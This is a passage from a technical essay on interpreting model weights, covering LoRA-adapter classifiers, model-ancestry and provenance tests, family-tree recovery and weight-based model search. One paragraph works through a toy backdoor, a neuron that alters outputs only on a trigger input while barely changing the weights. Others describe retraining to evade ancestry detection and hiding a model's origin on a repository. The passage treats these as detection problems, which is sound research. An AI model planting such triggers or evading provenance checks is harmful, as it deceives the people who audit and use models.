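Training data is easier to study with LoRA adapters, since one person can make thousands from the same base model. *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models* (Duszenko and Bielak, 2025) presents the largest public collection, with 100,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion, and tests its methods on subsets of up to 50,000. Each adapter was trained on 4 to 15 photographs of one of 264 concepts, such as a particular breed of dog. The task is to identify which of ten general classes the concept belongs to. All the adapters had the same learning rate and number of training steps, so these settings could not reveal the class.

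The table gives the accuracy of a small neural network with different inputs. Guessing would give 10%.

| Input | 1,000 adapters | 10,000 adapters | 50,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99,648 weights | 15.6% | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| Principal components (200, 200 and 1,000) | 42.2% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Statistics of the whole vector | 16.2% | 64.8% | 93.2% |
| Statistics of each matrix | 33.2% | 44.2% | 63.7% |

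Scores on the full weights rise steeply with the number of examples. The scores in the first and third rows are within about one point of each other at every size, which implies that five numbers (the mean, standard deviation, median, minimum and maximum of all the weights) identify the subject of the photographs as well as the full weights do. This is hard to explain, because all of these except the median can be worked out from the statistics of each matrix, which scored 30 points lower. There may be an error in the experiment.

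With only 1,000 adapters, a single cross-attention layer was enough for 97.0% accuracy. Cross-attention layers bring information from the text prompt into the picture. Most self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to one another, did little better than guessing, though a few reached about 60%.

A classifier could identify an adapter's class from its training prompt, without any information about the photographs. Every adapter was trained with the prompt "a photo of sks" followed by the name of its general class, such as "dog". In a linear layer y = Wx, the gradient for W is the product of the error signal and the input x. In the layers that take text as input, x represents the words of the prompt, so training leaves a trace of those words in the adapter. The self-attention layers that reached 60% are better evidence of a trace from the photographs, although the prompt also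 affects them indirectly. Training all the adapters with the same neutral prompt would separate the two explanations.

Duszenko and Bielak also tried to detect adapters trained on sexually explicit images. They trained 160 adapters, half on explicit anime pictures and half on ordinary photographs, and kept 32 (20%) for testing. Their best classifier was right 98.1% of the time. But they chose the best layer by its score in the evaluation, which can inflate the result with so few test adapters. The classifier might also have been detecting drawings rather than explicit content.

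According to Duszenko and Bielak, *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama and others, 2024) uses an adapter's singular values to predict how many images it was trained on. The method finds the adapters with the most similar singular values among those whose dataset sizes are known, and bases its estimate on those sizes. The data consisted of 25,000 examples, saved at several points in the training of about 2,000 adapters.

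Estimating dataset size from a model's weights matters for privacy because the model's outputs do not normally show how many pictures it was trained on. Someone trying to reconstruct those pictures could use the estimate to judge how many were still missing. A fair test of the estimate has to hold the number of training steps fixed. If every adapter is instead trained for the same number of passes over its data, one with more pictures also receives more updates, and its singular values may reflect only the extra updates.

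### The W2T encoder

In *Learning on LoRAs* (2024), Putterman and others introduced GLNet, an encoder for adapters that gives the same result for B and A as for BG and G⁻¹A. According to Duszenko and Bielak, they used about 8,000 adapters in all to predict face attributes, performance on downstream tasks and which data had been part of the training set. The W2T encoder of Han and colleagues achieves the same invariance by converting each adapter to its canonical form first. It then has four steps:

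1. Take the components of the update to each weight matrix, each with its singular value σ and directions u and v. The adapters in their main tests have eight components per matrix.
2. Turn each component into a token. Small trainable maps compress u and v and combine them into a vector z. Another small network uses log(1 + σ) to compute two vectors, γ and β, and the token is z·(1 + tanh γ) + β, entry by entry. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the singular value can scale each entry of z by a factor between 0 and 2.
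3. Pass the tokens for one matrix through a transformer, then average them with weights proportional to σ, so that strong components count for more.
4. Label each matrix's vector with its layer and type, pass all the vectors through a second transformer and combine them into one embedding.

Han and colleagues trained and tested the encoder on four collections of adapters, using 80% of each for training and 10% for testing. In the face collection, each adapter was trained on 21 pictures of one celebrity. The bird adapters were trained on one photograph each, and the emotion adapters on one short text each. The adapters in the last collection were all trained on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but with different training settings.

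For yes-or-no attributes, F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the predictor finds. Macro-F1 averages this score over all attributes, so rare ones count as much as common ones. For accuracy on ARC-Easy, the Pearson correlation compares the predicted and true values, and the Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. The "raw" column gives the best score among three encoders that ignore the ambiguity in B and A, and the GLNet scores come from Han and colleagues' own tests.

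| Property | Adapters | Measure | Raw B and A | GLNet | W2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 face attributes | 10,177 | AUROC | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | | Macro-F1 | 15.6% | 48.6% | 50.4% |
| 312 bird attributes | 11,788 | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| | | Macro-F1 | 7.4% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| 28 emotions | 20,000 | AUROC | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| | | Macro-F1 | 2.9% | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC-Easy accuracy | 10,000 | Pearson | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
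| | | Spearman | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The face result is solid because each celebrity has only one adapter, so no one appears in both the training and test sets. GLNet does almost as well as W2T, which suggests that an encoder must handle the ambiguity but can use either model's method. W2T, trained only on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4, still had an AUROC of 0.89 on adapters for the closely related version 1.5. Its yes-or-no decisions were weaker, with a macro-F1 of 50.4%.

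W2T predicts emotions better than the alternatives do but is still of little practical use, probably because these adapters learned so little. Each made one to four passes over a single text, which presumably means one to four updates. The face adapters received 100 to 200 updates, mostly at higher learning rates. The score may therefore reflect very short training more than language adapters in general.

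### Accuracy or the training recipe?

Training settings affect a network's accuracy and leave traces in its weights, so a predictor could estimate accuracy by identifying the settings. In Eilertsen and colleagues' networks, the initialisation had the greatest effect on accuracy, followed by the activation function and the optimiser. These three settings were also the easiest to identify from the weights.

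The simplest control is to predict accuracy from the training settings alone. Unterthiner and colleagues found that the learning rate by itself predicts almost nothing (R² below 0.04), but all the settings together reach an R² of 0.92–0.94. Most of the information about accuracy in this zoo's weights could therefore come from the settings. However, the settings leave 6.5–8.2% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, while the layer statistics leave only 0.7–1.6%, so the weights account for at least three quarters of what the settings miss.

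This is good but not conclusive evidence that the weights contain information about accuracy that the settings do not. The same settings can give different accuracies with different random seeds, and the weights reflect how each run turned out. However, a predictor with more training examples might extract more from the settings, so 0.92–0.94 is a lower limit on what they can explain.

Training several networks with the same settings can make the problem worse. Unterthiner and colleagues used each combination of settings only once. They criticise an earlier study by Jiang and others for training three networks with each combination and not keeping them together when dividing the data into training and test sets. In that collection, the gap between training and test accuracy varied about a hundred times less among networks with the same settings than among all networks. A predictor could therefore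 score well by matching a test network to one in the training set with the same settings. Including many checkpoints from one training run carries the same risk.

A predictor that had only learned to identify good training recipes could also succeed on a new dataset. Unterthiner and colleagues drew the training settings for all four datasets from the same ranges, and Eilertsen and colleagues found that settings that work well on one image dataset tend to work well on others. The ResNets are a stricter test because another group trained them, and the much lower scores on them are consistent with some reliance on the recipe.

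A stronger control compares networks that differ in only some respects. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) does this with about 150 image classifiers from a public competition. The classifiers fall into groups, and those within a group have the same depth and differ only in settings such as batch size and dropout. In one of the competition's two tasks, pooling the groups reversed the relationship between α and accuracy.

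Suppose, for example, that two shallow networks have α values of 2.5 and 3.0 and accuracies of 80% and 78%, while two deep networks have α values of 4.0 and 4.5 and accuracies of 90% and 88%. At each depth, the network with the smaller α is more accurate, but both deep networks have larger α values and higher accuracies than the shallow ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

In the competition data, smaller α went with higher accuracy in every group of equal depth, as the theory predicts. In one task, the correlation between accuracy and the size of the largest singular values had the expected sign when Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, but generally the wrong sign within them. A measure can thus look useful across a mixed collection only because it tracks depth. Depth does not explain the result for α in these small classifiers, although the settings that varied within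 each group could still explain part of it.

The training recipe is less of a concern when predicting properties of the training data. Han and colleagues varied the learning rate and number of steps for their face adapters, but there is no obvious reason why adapters for people with beards would get a different learning rate from adapters for people without. If the settings are unrelated to the property, they add noise but can't help predict it. Shortcuts such as the class names in Duszenko and Bielak's prompts are the greater risk for training-data properties.

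The objection applies more strongly to the ARC-Easy result. The 10,000 adapters were trained with learning rates that differed by up to a factor of 60, and for between one and four passes over the data. Both settings affect the size of the update, which the singular values directly reflect. Han and colleagues do not report how well the settings alone predict accuracy, so it is unknown how much of the 0.99 correlation comes from them.

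The Pearson correlation also makes ranking the adapters look easier than it is. One of the encoders that used raw B and A matrices had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.71. This can happen when most adapters have similar accuracies and a few are far worse, because an encoder can get a high Pearson correlation just by identifying those few. W2T's Spearman correlation of 0.95 is a better measure of how well it ranks adapters, and GLNet's is nearly as high.

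Another experiment shows that W2T's embeddings contain information about more than the training recipe. Han and colleagues used the encoder they had trained to predict ARC-Easy accuracy, without further training, to search 1,296 adapters trained on four other tasks. The 600 queries were adapters with the same learning rate and number of passes, so these settings could not reveal a query's task. The score, NDCG@10, gives more credit to correct results near the top and is 100% if all of the top ten are for the right task. Random ordering would score about 25%.

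W2T averaged 65.7%, compared with 44.0% for GLNet and 35.7% for the cosine similarity of the raw weights. It scored 99.1% on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of the same kind of questions, and 88.0% on programming problems, but only 25.0% on school mathematics, no better than chance. The embeddings therefore contain information about some tasks, but this doesn't show whether the accuracy estimates depend on anything beyond learning rate and training length. A test on adapters with identical settings and different random seeds could answer that question.

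## In what senses can two models be similar, and which of them do weights reveal?

Two models can be similar in at least five ways. Their weights can be close together, they can descend from a common ancestor, they can have learned from similar data, they can compute the same function, or they can have similar internal representations of their inputs. Models are often similar in one of these ways but not another, so anyone who calls two models "similar" has to specify the relation before drawing conclusions about copying, quality or safety. Weights are strongest as evidence of common ancestry.

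### Five relations and how to measure them

Two models with the same architecture have nearby weights if the distance between their weight vectors is small, or if the cosine similarity is close to 1. Both measures compare the weights position by position.

Two models have common ancestry if one inherits weights from the other, or both inherit weights from the same earlier model, through fine-tuning, quantisation, merging or pruning (removing some of the weights). Ancestry depends on how the models were made, so no measure of distance between them can define it. We can test for it by calculating a p-value, which is the probability that models that started from independent random weights would resemble each other at least as much.

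A direct measure of how similar two models' training data is would be the share of examples that the two training sets have in common. Researchers who have only the weights usually use a weaker measure, which is how often a classifier can pick a model's training set from a list of candidates.

Two models compute the same function to the extent that they agree on inputs x drawn from a stated distribution D:

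agreement(f, g; D) = the probability that f(x) and g(x) give the same answer

For language models, a finer measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions for the next token, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. Either measure can give a different result if D changes.

The standard index for internal representations is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and others introduced in 2019. We run the same inputs through both models and record one layer's activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per input and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's average, we compute:

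CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If each layer has one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons' activations. For example, if three inputs give activations of 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 1, 3 and 2 in the other, the correlation is 0.5 and CKA is 0.25. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. It does not change when we reorder the neurons, and the two layers can have different widths.

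### Cases that separate them

A copy with shuffled neurons has the same function, ancestry and training data as the original, and a CKA of 1 in corresponding layers, but its weights can be far from the original's. In *Training Leaves Traces*, cosine similarity of the weights detected descendants with an AUROC of 1.0 on a benchmark of small networks. Shuffling the neurons lowered the AUROC to 0.86, and rescaling them as well lowered it to 0.80.

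A fine-tune with one planted behaviour can have nearly the same weights as the original model but behave differently on inputs that contain a trigger. Suppose a network normally takes inputs between 0 and 1 and has a hidden neuron h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) with an outgoing weight of 0. Changing that weight to 0.1 moves the weight vector by only 0.1 and doesn't affect the output on any normal input, because h is 0 for all of them. On the trigger input (50, 50), h is 98 and the output changes by 9.8.

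Ordinary fine-tunes of one base can also behave very differently. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested over 2,000 models from four families. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, a rarely downloaded fine-tune answered 96.0% of a sample of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version. On a mixture of tasks, a randomly picked model from that family scored 60.1% on average, and the best scored 74.7%.

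Distillation can produce similar behaviour with no inherited weights. *Training Leaves Traces* reports ancestry scores of about 0.002 for small language models distilled from a teacher and 0.003 for unrelated ones, on a scale where a model scores 1 against itself. This is a weak test, because distillation raised the students' agreement with their teacher by only 1.4 percentage points. A distilled model can also inherit weights, because a developer can start the student from some of the teacher's layers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) lists DistilGPT2 as related to GPT-2, and its test detects the link.

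Two training runs with different random seeds can share their data and recipe but no ancestry. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with seven billion weights each on the same dataset, using different starting weights and data order. They applied four tests of ancestry at each of four points in training. The 16 p-values ranged from 0.027 to 0.93, about what would be expected by chance for unrelated models.

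The table shows which relations each kind of measure can detect.

| Measure | Nearby weights | Common ancestry | Training data | Function | Representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance or cosine of raw weights | Yes | If neuron order is intact | No | No | No |
| Independence tests, shuffle-proof signatures | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Classifier trained on labelled networks | No | No | Among known candidates | If the labels describe it | No |
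| Output agreement or divergence | No | No | No | On the chosen inputs | No |
| CKA | No | Weakly | No | No | On the chosen inputs |

CKA gives some evidence of ancestry because fine-tuned models keep much of their parent's internal representation. It detected ancestry with an AUROC of 0.83 on the small networks in *Training Leaves Traces* and 0.86 on the language models. Output divergence is less useful, as Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's predictions differed more from those of its descendant CodeLlama than from those of two independently trained models.

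### Testing for a common ancestor

Using a similarity score to establish ancestry requires deciding how high the score must be. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises most existing methods for relying on empirical thresholds or learned classifiers, which offer no statistical guarantee. Zhu and colleagues obtain exact p-values by using the fact that the order of the neurons is arbitrary.

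Standard training treats all the hidden neurons in a layer alike. If we had shuffled a model's starting weights, training would have produced the same final model with its neurons shuffled in the same way. Every order was therefore equally likely, which leads to a simple test:

1. Measure the similarity between model 1 and model 2, for example by the distance between their weights.
2. Shuffle model 1's neurons at random, without changing its function, and measure again. Do this 99 times.
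3. Rank the original among the 100 measurements. If it is the most similar, p = 0.01.

If the models are independent, the original order has no special connection to model 2 and is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. A fine-tune inherits its parent's neuron order, so the original order ranks first. The guarantee of equally likely ranks depends on how model 1 was initialised and trained, but not on how model 2 was trained or what data either model learned from.

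Xu and others had rejected weight distance as a sign of ancestry, because some related models are farther apart than some unrelated ones. But Zhu and colleagues got reliable results from the same distance. They suggest that comparing each pair with its own shuffled copies puts all the distances on a common scale.

With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01. A faster version without shuffling pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, one to one, and checks whether the pairing follows the original order. For unrelated models, all pairings are equally likely, so the probability of any result is known in advance. With five neurons, a perfect match would have a 1 in 120 chance. The layers compared in Llama 2 7B have 11,008 neurons each, and the test combines the evidence from all 32 layers.

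Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, p was too small for standard computer arithmetic to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁷). One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than Llama 2, an increase of more than a third. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, is related to Llama 2 70B.

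### When someone has shuffled the neurons

Anyone can defeat the fast test by shuffling a fine-tune's neurons. The robust version uses a feature of Llama-type models, in which each hidden neuron has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies their results. A shuffle that preserves the model's function presumably has to move both sets together. The test pairs the neurons of the two models twice, once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, and checks whether the pairings agree. Both pairings recover the same shuffle if one model is a shuffled fine-tune of the other, but there is no reason to expect them to agree if the models are unrelated.

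This version's p-values have not been proven valid, and computing them requires running both models on some text. In practice, the p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be, and those for all the related pairs were again vanishingly small. The test also works across different architectures. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when pruning it to make the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2.

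Another experiment replaced the feed-forward layers of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, one at a time with a wider layer trained from random weights to imitate the original. The test still linked every replacement to Llama 2. This robustness is impressive, but it blurs the definition of ancestry, because the replacement layers inherited no weights and the test must have responded to what they compute. It probably worked because the rest of the model, which was inherited, still determined what each layer's inputs and outputs meant.

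*Training Leaves Traces* describes a faster method that needs only weights. It multiplies a hidden layer's outgoing weight matrix by its incoming one, which gives a product that doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. In the two-neuron network from the earlier symmetry example, v = [3, 1] and W = [[1, 0], [0, 2]] give vW = [3, 2]. The swapped copy, with v = [1, 3] and W = [[0, 2], [1, 0]], also gives [3, 2]. Rescaling a neuron also leaves the product unchanged.

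The products of unrelated models are slightly similar, because training pushes all networks with skip connections towards a multiple of the identity matrix. The method subtracts this shared part from each product, then computes the cosine similarity of the remainders and averages it over the layers. Against Llama 2 7B, two fine-tunes scored above 0.99 and seven unrelated models of the same shape scored below 0.001. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored only 0.336. The method requires both models to have the same depth and width. An attacker can also lower the score by deliberately retraining a model. In a test on small networks, this brought a descendant's score down to the threshold for unrelated models with a performance loss of only 1.5%, although pushing it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%.

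### Finding the parent

These tests are symmetric, so they can show that two models are related, but not whether one is the other's parent or both descend from a third. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) try to reconstruct whole family trees with MoTHer, a method that combines the distances between models with a statistic that changes during training.

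The distance between two models' weights suggests whether they are directly linked. In a tree of 21 fully fine-tuned models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between the models in the tree. For models made with LoRA, MoTHer instead uses the rank of the weight difference. If adapters of rank 8 and 16 modify the same base, the resulting models differ from the base by matrices of those ranks, but usually differ from each other by a matrix of rank 24. The shortest links therefore connect the models to their parent.

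The direction of a link comes from kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread is due to outliers:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / [average of (w − μ)²]²

Here w is a weight and μ is the layer's average. Four weights of −1 and four of 1 have a kurtosis of 1. Changing one −1 to −3 and one 1 to 3 raises the kurtosis to 2.33. In the models that Horwitz and colleagues examined, kurtosis rose almost steadily during general pretraining and fell during specialised fine-tuning. A parent should therefore have a higher kurtosis than its fine-tunes.

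Suppose models A and B are 1.0 apart, B and C are 1.0 apart, and A and C are 1.4 apart. The short distances link A to B and B to C. Suppose also that the kurtosis values of A, B and C are 3.6, 3.4 and 3.1. If the later models were fine-tuned from the earlier ones, the order of descent is A, B, C. If they came from further general training, the order is C, B, A. MoTHer cannot determine which kind of training took place, so the user has to specify it.

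For larger collections, MoTHer first groups the models into families by distance. Within each family, it adds a penalty to every link whose direction conflicts with the kurtosis. It then finds the set of links that gives every model except the root exactly one parent, with the lowest total of distances and penalties.

Horwitz and colleagues tested this on groups of 105 vision transformers, with five families in each group. A link counted as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was 100% for LoRA fine-tunes with varying ranks, 96% for those with equal ranks and 94% for full fine-tunes. For a mixture of LoRA and full fine-tuning, they report both 83% and 90%. Accuracy fell to 79% in a deeper family of 121 models. The errors in the fully fine-tuned families came from kurtosis indicating the wrong direction. On five public versions of Stable Diffusion, MoTHer got all but one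 link right, misidentifying version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 when the two were siblings.

### What the atlas found on Hugging Face

Public repositories proved much harder. For their model atlas, a map of models and the links between them, Horwitz and colleagues tried MoTHer on three model families from Hugging Face with documented links. The table compares its accuracy with that of two alternatives.

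| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach every model to the most common parent | 15.0% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| MoTHer | 32.8% | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| Atlas method | 78.9% | 80.4% | 85.1% |

Real families often break MoTHer's assumptions. An exact duplicate of a parent is just as close to the children as the parent is. A developer who tries many settings can produce siblings that are closer to one another than to their parent. Checkpoints from one training run form a chain rather than a set of siblings, and the two patterns are often hard to tell apart by distance alone. Merged models have several parents, so the structure is not a tree.

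The atlas method adds rules based on such patterns. It assumes that duplicates and quantised copies have no children, which held for 99.4% of quantised models. It also assumes that parents appear on the site before their children, which held for 99.7% of documented pairs. To tell a chain of checkpoints from a set of siblings, it checks whether the models with the closest weights also have the closest upload dates. The rule about quantised copies matters most for Llama, where accuracy falls to 36.6% without it.

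The improvement therefore does not show that weights alone are enough to reconstruct a family. The method relies largely on upload dates to tell parent from child, and it copies a merged model's parents from the model card when the card names them. Its rules also assume that people use the site in the usual way. Someone hiding a model's origin could make the rules fail, for example by uploading a fine-tune of someone else's unreleased model before the owner publishes the original.

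The documented links differ between computer vision and language. Among more than 314,000 models, over 96% of the vision models are one step from their root, compared with 55% of the language models. More than 5% of the language models are at least five steps away. Merging is about 35 times more common in language than in vision. Of the 33,870 parent models, 1,612 have been deleted from the site. One of these, a widely used copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, still had 3,038 references to it.

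A model's relatives also help to predict its behaviour. The Mistral-7B family has about 17,500 models, but only 300 had a known score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. Predicting a model's score from the average of its five nearest neighbours in the atlas gave an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored the family structure. The scores came from model cards, so any that uploaders had copied from a parent's card would make the method look more accurate than it is. Kahana and colleagues also found large differences within families, and the best models did not cluster near the root or along predictable paths, so relatives are a better guide to typical performance than to the exceptions.

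### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Weights can sometimes also identify the parents of a merged model. Most merging methods take roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights. If two fine-tunes have values of 1.02 and 0.99 at one position, a merge that is 70% the first and 30% the second has a value of 1.011 there. Hundreds of thousands of such positions are enough to determine the shares, though a single one is not. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the shares by least squares, requiring them to add up to one. This constraint lets them use differences from the base model, which is essential because the parents' raw weights are almost identical.

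For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones. For another, whose shares varied from layer to layer, the estimated and true shares correlated at 0.999. Deciding whether a model is a merge is harder. The tool measures how much better a mixture fits than the best single parent, on a scale where an exact merge scores near 1. A merge with further fine-tuning scores around 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune can score 0.25, because adding an irrelevant parent always improves the fit a little. The tool's cut-off of 0.30 therefore leaves a narrow margin.

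### Similar training data

The *MLDS* collection provides direct evidence that training data affects where networks lie in weight space. Its networks learned to imitate simple machines that turn a sequence of input signals into outputs. The analysis flattened each network's weights into a vector, then plotted the vectors in two dimensions using UMAP, without labels. With 500 networks per machine, networks trained on the same machine's data already formed visible clusters.

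A small change to the training data can be enough to make two groups of networks distinguishable by their weights. A modified version of each of the five machines inverts its next three outputs after a secret sequence of three commands. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats each weight separately, distinguished networks trained on the original and modified versions with 99–100% accuracy for three of the machines. For the other two, its accuracy was only 55% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

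However, networks in this collection that were trained on the same data also compute nearly the same function, because the project accepted only those that imitated their machine almost perfectly. The clusters could therefore reflect either shared training data or shared function. Comparing networks trained on two separate samples of the same machine's behaviour would help to show which.

It is also surprising that raw weight vectors cluster at all, since networks with different random starting weights should have their neurons in unrelated orders. Shared starting weights would explain the clusters. Otherwise, they must come from features that don't change when hidden neurons are reordered, such as the typical size of the weights in each layer, or the biases of the output neurons, whose order is fixed.

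Language models provide evidence that a training recipe can leave such features. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared models of different sizes from the same series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each type of weight matrix, they calculated the overall size of the weights in every layer (the square root of the sum of their squares), which gave a profile across the layers. They then stretched the shorter profile to match the longer one and correlated the two. Over more than 110 pairs of models, the scores were generally lowest for independent models, higher for models in the same series and highest for those with a shared base. Models in a series share an architecture and training recipe as well as data, so this result cannot isolate the effect of the data.

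The profiles of Chen and colleagues bear on the dispute over Huawei's Pangu model. When the weights in a matrix average about zero, their overall size is their standard deviation multiplied by a constant, so these profiles are close to the measurements that Huawei's accusers used. Similar profiles can come from a similar architecture and training recipe, without any inherited weights.

### Which similarity does an embedding capture?

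The distance between two models' embeddings depends on how the encoder was trained. If it was trained to reconstruct weights, the distance mainly reflects how close the models' weights are. In a collection with several base models, this should also group models by ancestry. But a planted behaviour that changes few weights has little effect on the reconstruction error, so the embedding may omit it.

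An encoder trained on labels captures whatever helps to predict them. If the label is accuracy, two models with different ancestors, data and functions can have almost the same embedding because they are equally accurate. The embedding may also retain other information, but unpredictably, as shown by the W2T encoder's uneven results in searching for adapters by task.

Contrasting models with datasets trains the encoder to place each model near an embedding of its own training data and away from the embeddings of other datasets. The aim is to place models trained on similar data close together, but the data embedding determines which datasets count as similar. If each dataset in the collection is paired with a particular base model, the encoder can also match models to datasets by recognising the base model.

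Probe responses show how a model behaves on the chosen probe inputs. Embeddings built from these responses can be similar for two models that share no weights, such as two training runs that differ only in their random seed, or a teacher and a student that imitates it well.

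## Can a suitable model be found by searching a collection of weights?

To search a collection, we turn the query into a vector z_q and look for the nearest model embedding. In the notation of the survey by Han and colleagues, the search returns the model whose weights θᵢ minimise the distance:

‖φ(θᵢ) − z_q‖

The query can be another model, a text such as "dog", a few example images or a whole dataset. A query that isn't a model needs its own encoder, trained to produce vectors that we can compare with the models' embeddings.

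*Model Lakes* (Pal, Bau and Miller, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a model to summarise legal documents in plain language. In September 2024 Hugging Face had about 1,950 models tagged for summarisation, and the user could not easily tell which had been trained on legal texts. The paper calls such a repository a model lake, meaning a large, varied collection of models stored with whatever documentation their makers supplied. Hugging Face offers keyword search over model names and documentation and, more recently, search over summaries written by a language model (Dong, Zhong and Miller, 2025, *ModelTables*), but neither helps much with a model that has no useful documentation.

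A search can aim to find any model that can do a task, such as a classifier with a "dog" class, or to find the model that does it best. A collection may contain hundreds of dog classifiers, and a search that returns a poor one has met only the first goal.

The usual score is top-k accuracy, also called recall at k, which is the share of queries with a correct result among the first k. If the first correct results for three queries are at ranks 1, 4 and 12, top-1 accuracy is 33% and top-5 accuracy is 67%. Scores depend heavily on the collection. If one model in 20 is correct, a random pick is correct 5% of the time, and ten random picks include a correct model 40% of the time.

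### ProbeX: matching one layer to a text

Fine-tunes of one base keep their neurons in the same order, which makes their weights easier to compare. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, measured how much this helps. They trained 500 small image classifiers from separate random weights and another 500 from one shared network that had been trained for a single pass over other data. Each classifier learned 25 of 50 possible classes, and a linear predictor had to identify those classes from the weights. It was right 84.4% of the time for the models with a shared start and 50.2% for the others, about the 50% expected from guessing. Adding models from three other families to the predictor's training set lowered its accuracy on the models with a shared start to 72.4%.

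Their method, ProbeX, therefore fits a separate predictor, or expert, to each family. It assigns a new model to the family with the nearest average weights, a rule that made no mistakes in their tests. This is practical because just 20 families contained half of the about 250,000 Hugging Face models with a recorded base.

Each expert reads a single layer:

1. Take the layer's weight matrix X. For a LoRA adapter, X is the product BA.
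2. Multiply X by 128 learned vectors u₁, u₂, …, called probes, to get the responses Xuₗ.
3. Reduce each response to 128 numbers with a shared matrix V, and apply ReLU.
4. Multiply each result by its own small matrix Mₗ and add them all up: e = Σₗ Mₗ ReLU(VᵀXuₗ).
5. Multiply e by a final matrix T to get the output.

ProbeX sends its probes through one layer, whereas ProbeGen sends them through the whole network. A probe with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere picks out column j of the layer's weight matrix X, so enough probes could recover every weight. With only 128 probes, ProbeX needs 2.3 million coefficients for a 768 × 768 layer and 100 yes-or-no outputs, compared with 59 million for an ordinary linear classifier.

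To make models searchable by text, Horwitz and colleagues trained the output to match embeddings from CLIP, a model that gives a picture and its description similar vectors. They used 10,000 adapters for Stable Diffusion, each trained on 5 to 10 pictures from one category of ImageNet. Half of the adapters were drawn from 200 categories, mostly animal breeds, and half from all 1,000. The table gives the expert's accuracy at choosing the right category name from a list, for adapters whose categories were left out of its training.

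| Method | 30 unseen categories | 150 unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Layer statistics | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Linear classifier on one layer | 70.6% | 34.3% |
| ProbeX | 89.8% | 50.5% |

These scores suggest that a text search would work but do not measure it, because they are for choosing a text to fit a given model rather than a model to fit a given text. In a test closer to search, Horwitz and colleagues identified an adapter's category from the nearest known adapter, with 91.3% accuracy using ProbeX embeddings and 83.3% using raw weights. When they instead averaged the distance to the two nearest adapters in each category, accuracy rose to 93.3% with ProbeX but fell to 38.9% with raw weights.

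Matching weights to text may be easier for image generators than for other models. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's own text encoder, and ProbeX scored only 56.4% on the 30 categories when BLIP2 replaced CLIP as the text model, though it scored 86.0% with OpenCLIP. The adapters' training prompts, built from templates such as "a photo of a", presumably also named the category, so an adapter's weights may reflect the words as well as the pictures. In preliminary tests on image classifiers, the text matching did not extend to unseen categories.

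Each new family needs its own expert. Training one takes less than ten minutes, but first somebody must assemble labelled models from that family.

### ProbeLog: searching for one class

ProbeX can also estimate which classes an image classifier was trained to recognize. On four families of classifiers, with each classifier trained on 50 of 100 classes, its predictions were correct for 70.5% to 88.5% of the classes, compared with 50% for guessing. But one embedding for a whole model is a poor way to find a single class, because a class such as "dog" may account for only a small part of the embedding. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each output of a classifier separately.

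Their method, ProbeLog, runs every classifier on the same list of pictures, usually 4,000 photographs of everyday scenes from a collection called COCO. The descriptor of output i of classifier f is the list of its responses:

φ(f, i) = [f(x₁)ᵢ, f(x₂)ᵢ, …, f(xₙ)ᵢ]

For a text query, CLIP measures how well each picture matches the text, which gives another list of n numbers. ProbeLog puts both lists on the same scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. It then compares them only on the pictures with the highest values in the query. Here is an example with four pictures:

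| | Dog picture | Sheep picture | Bus picture | Pizza picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query "dog" | 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Output for "dog" | 1.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| Output for "sheep" | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

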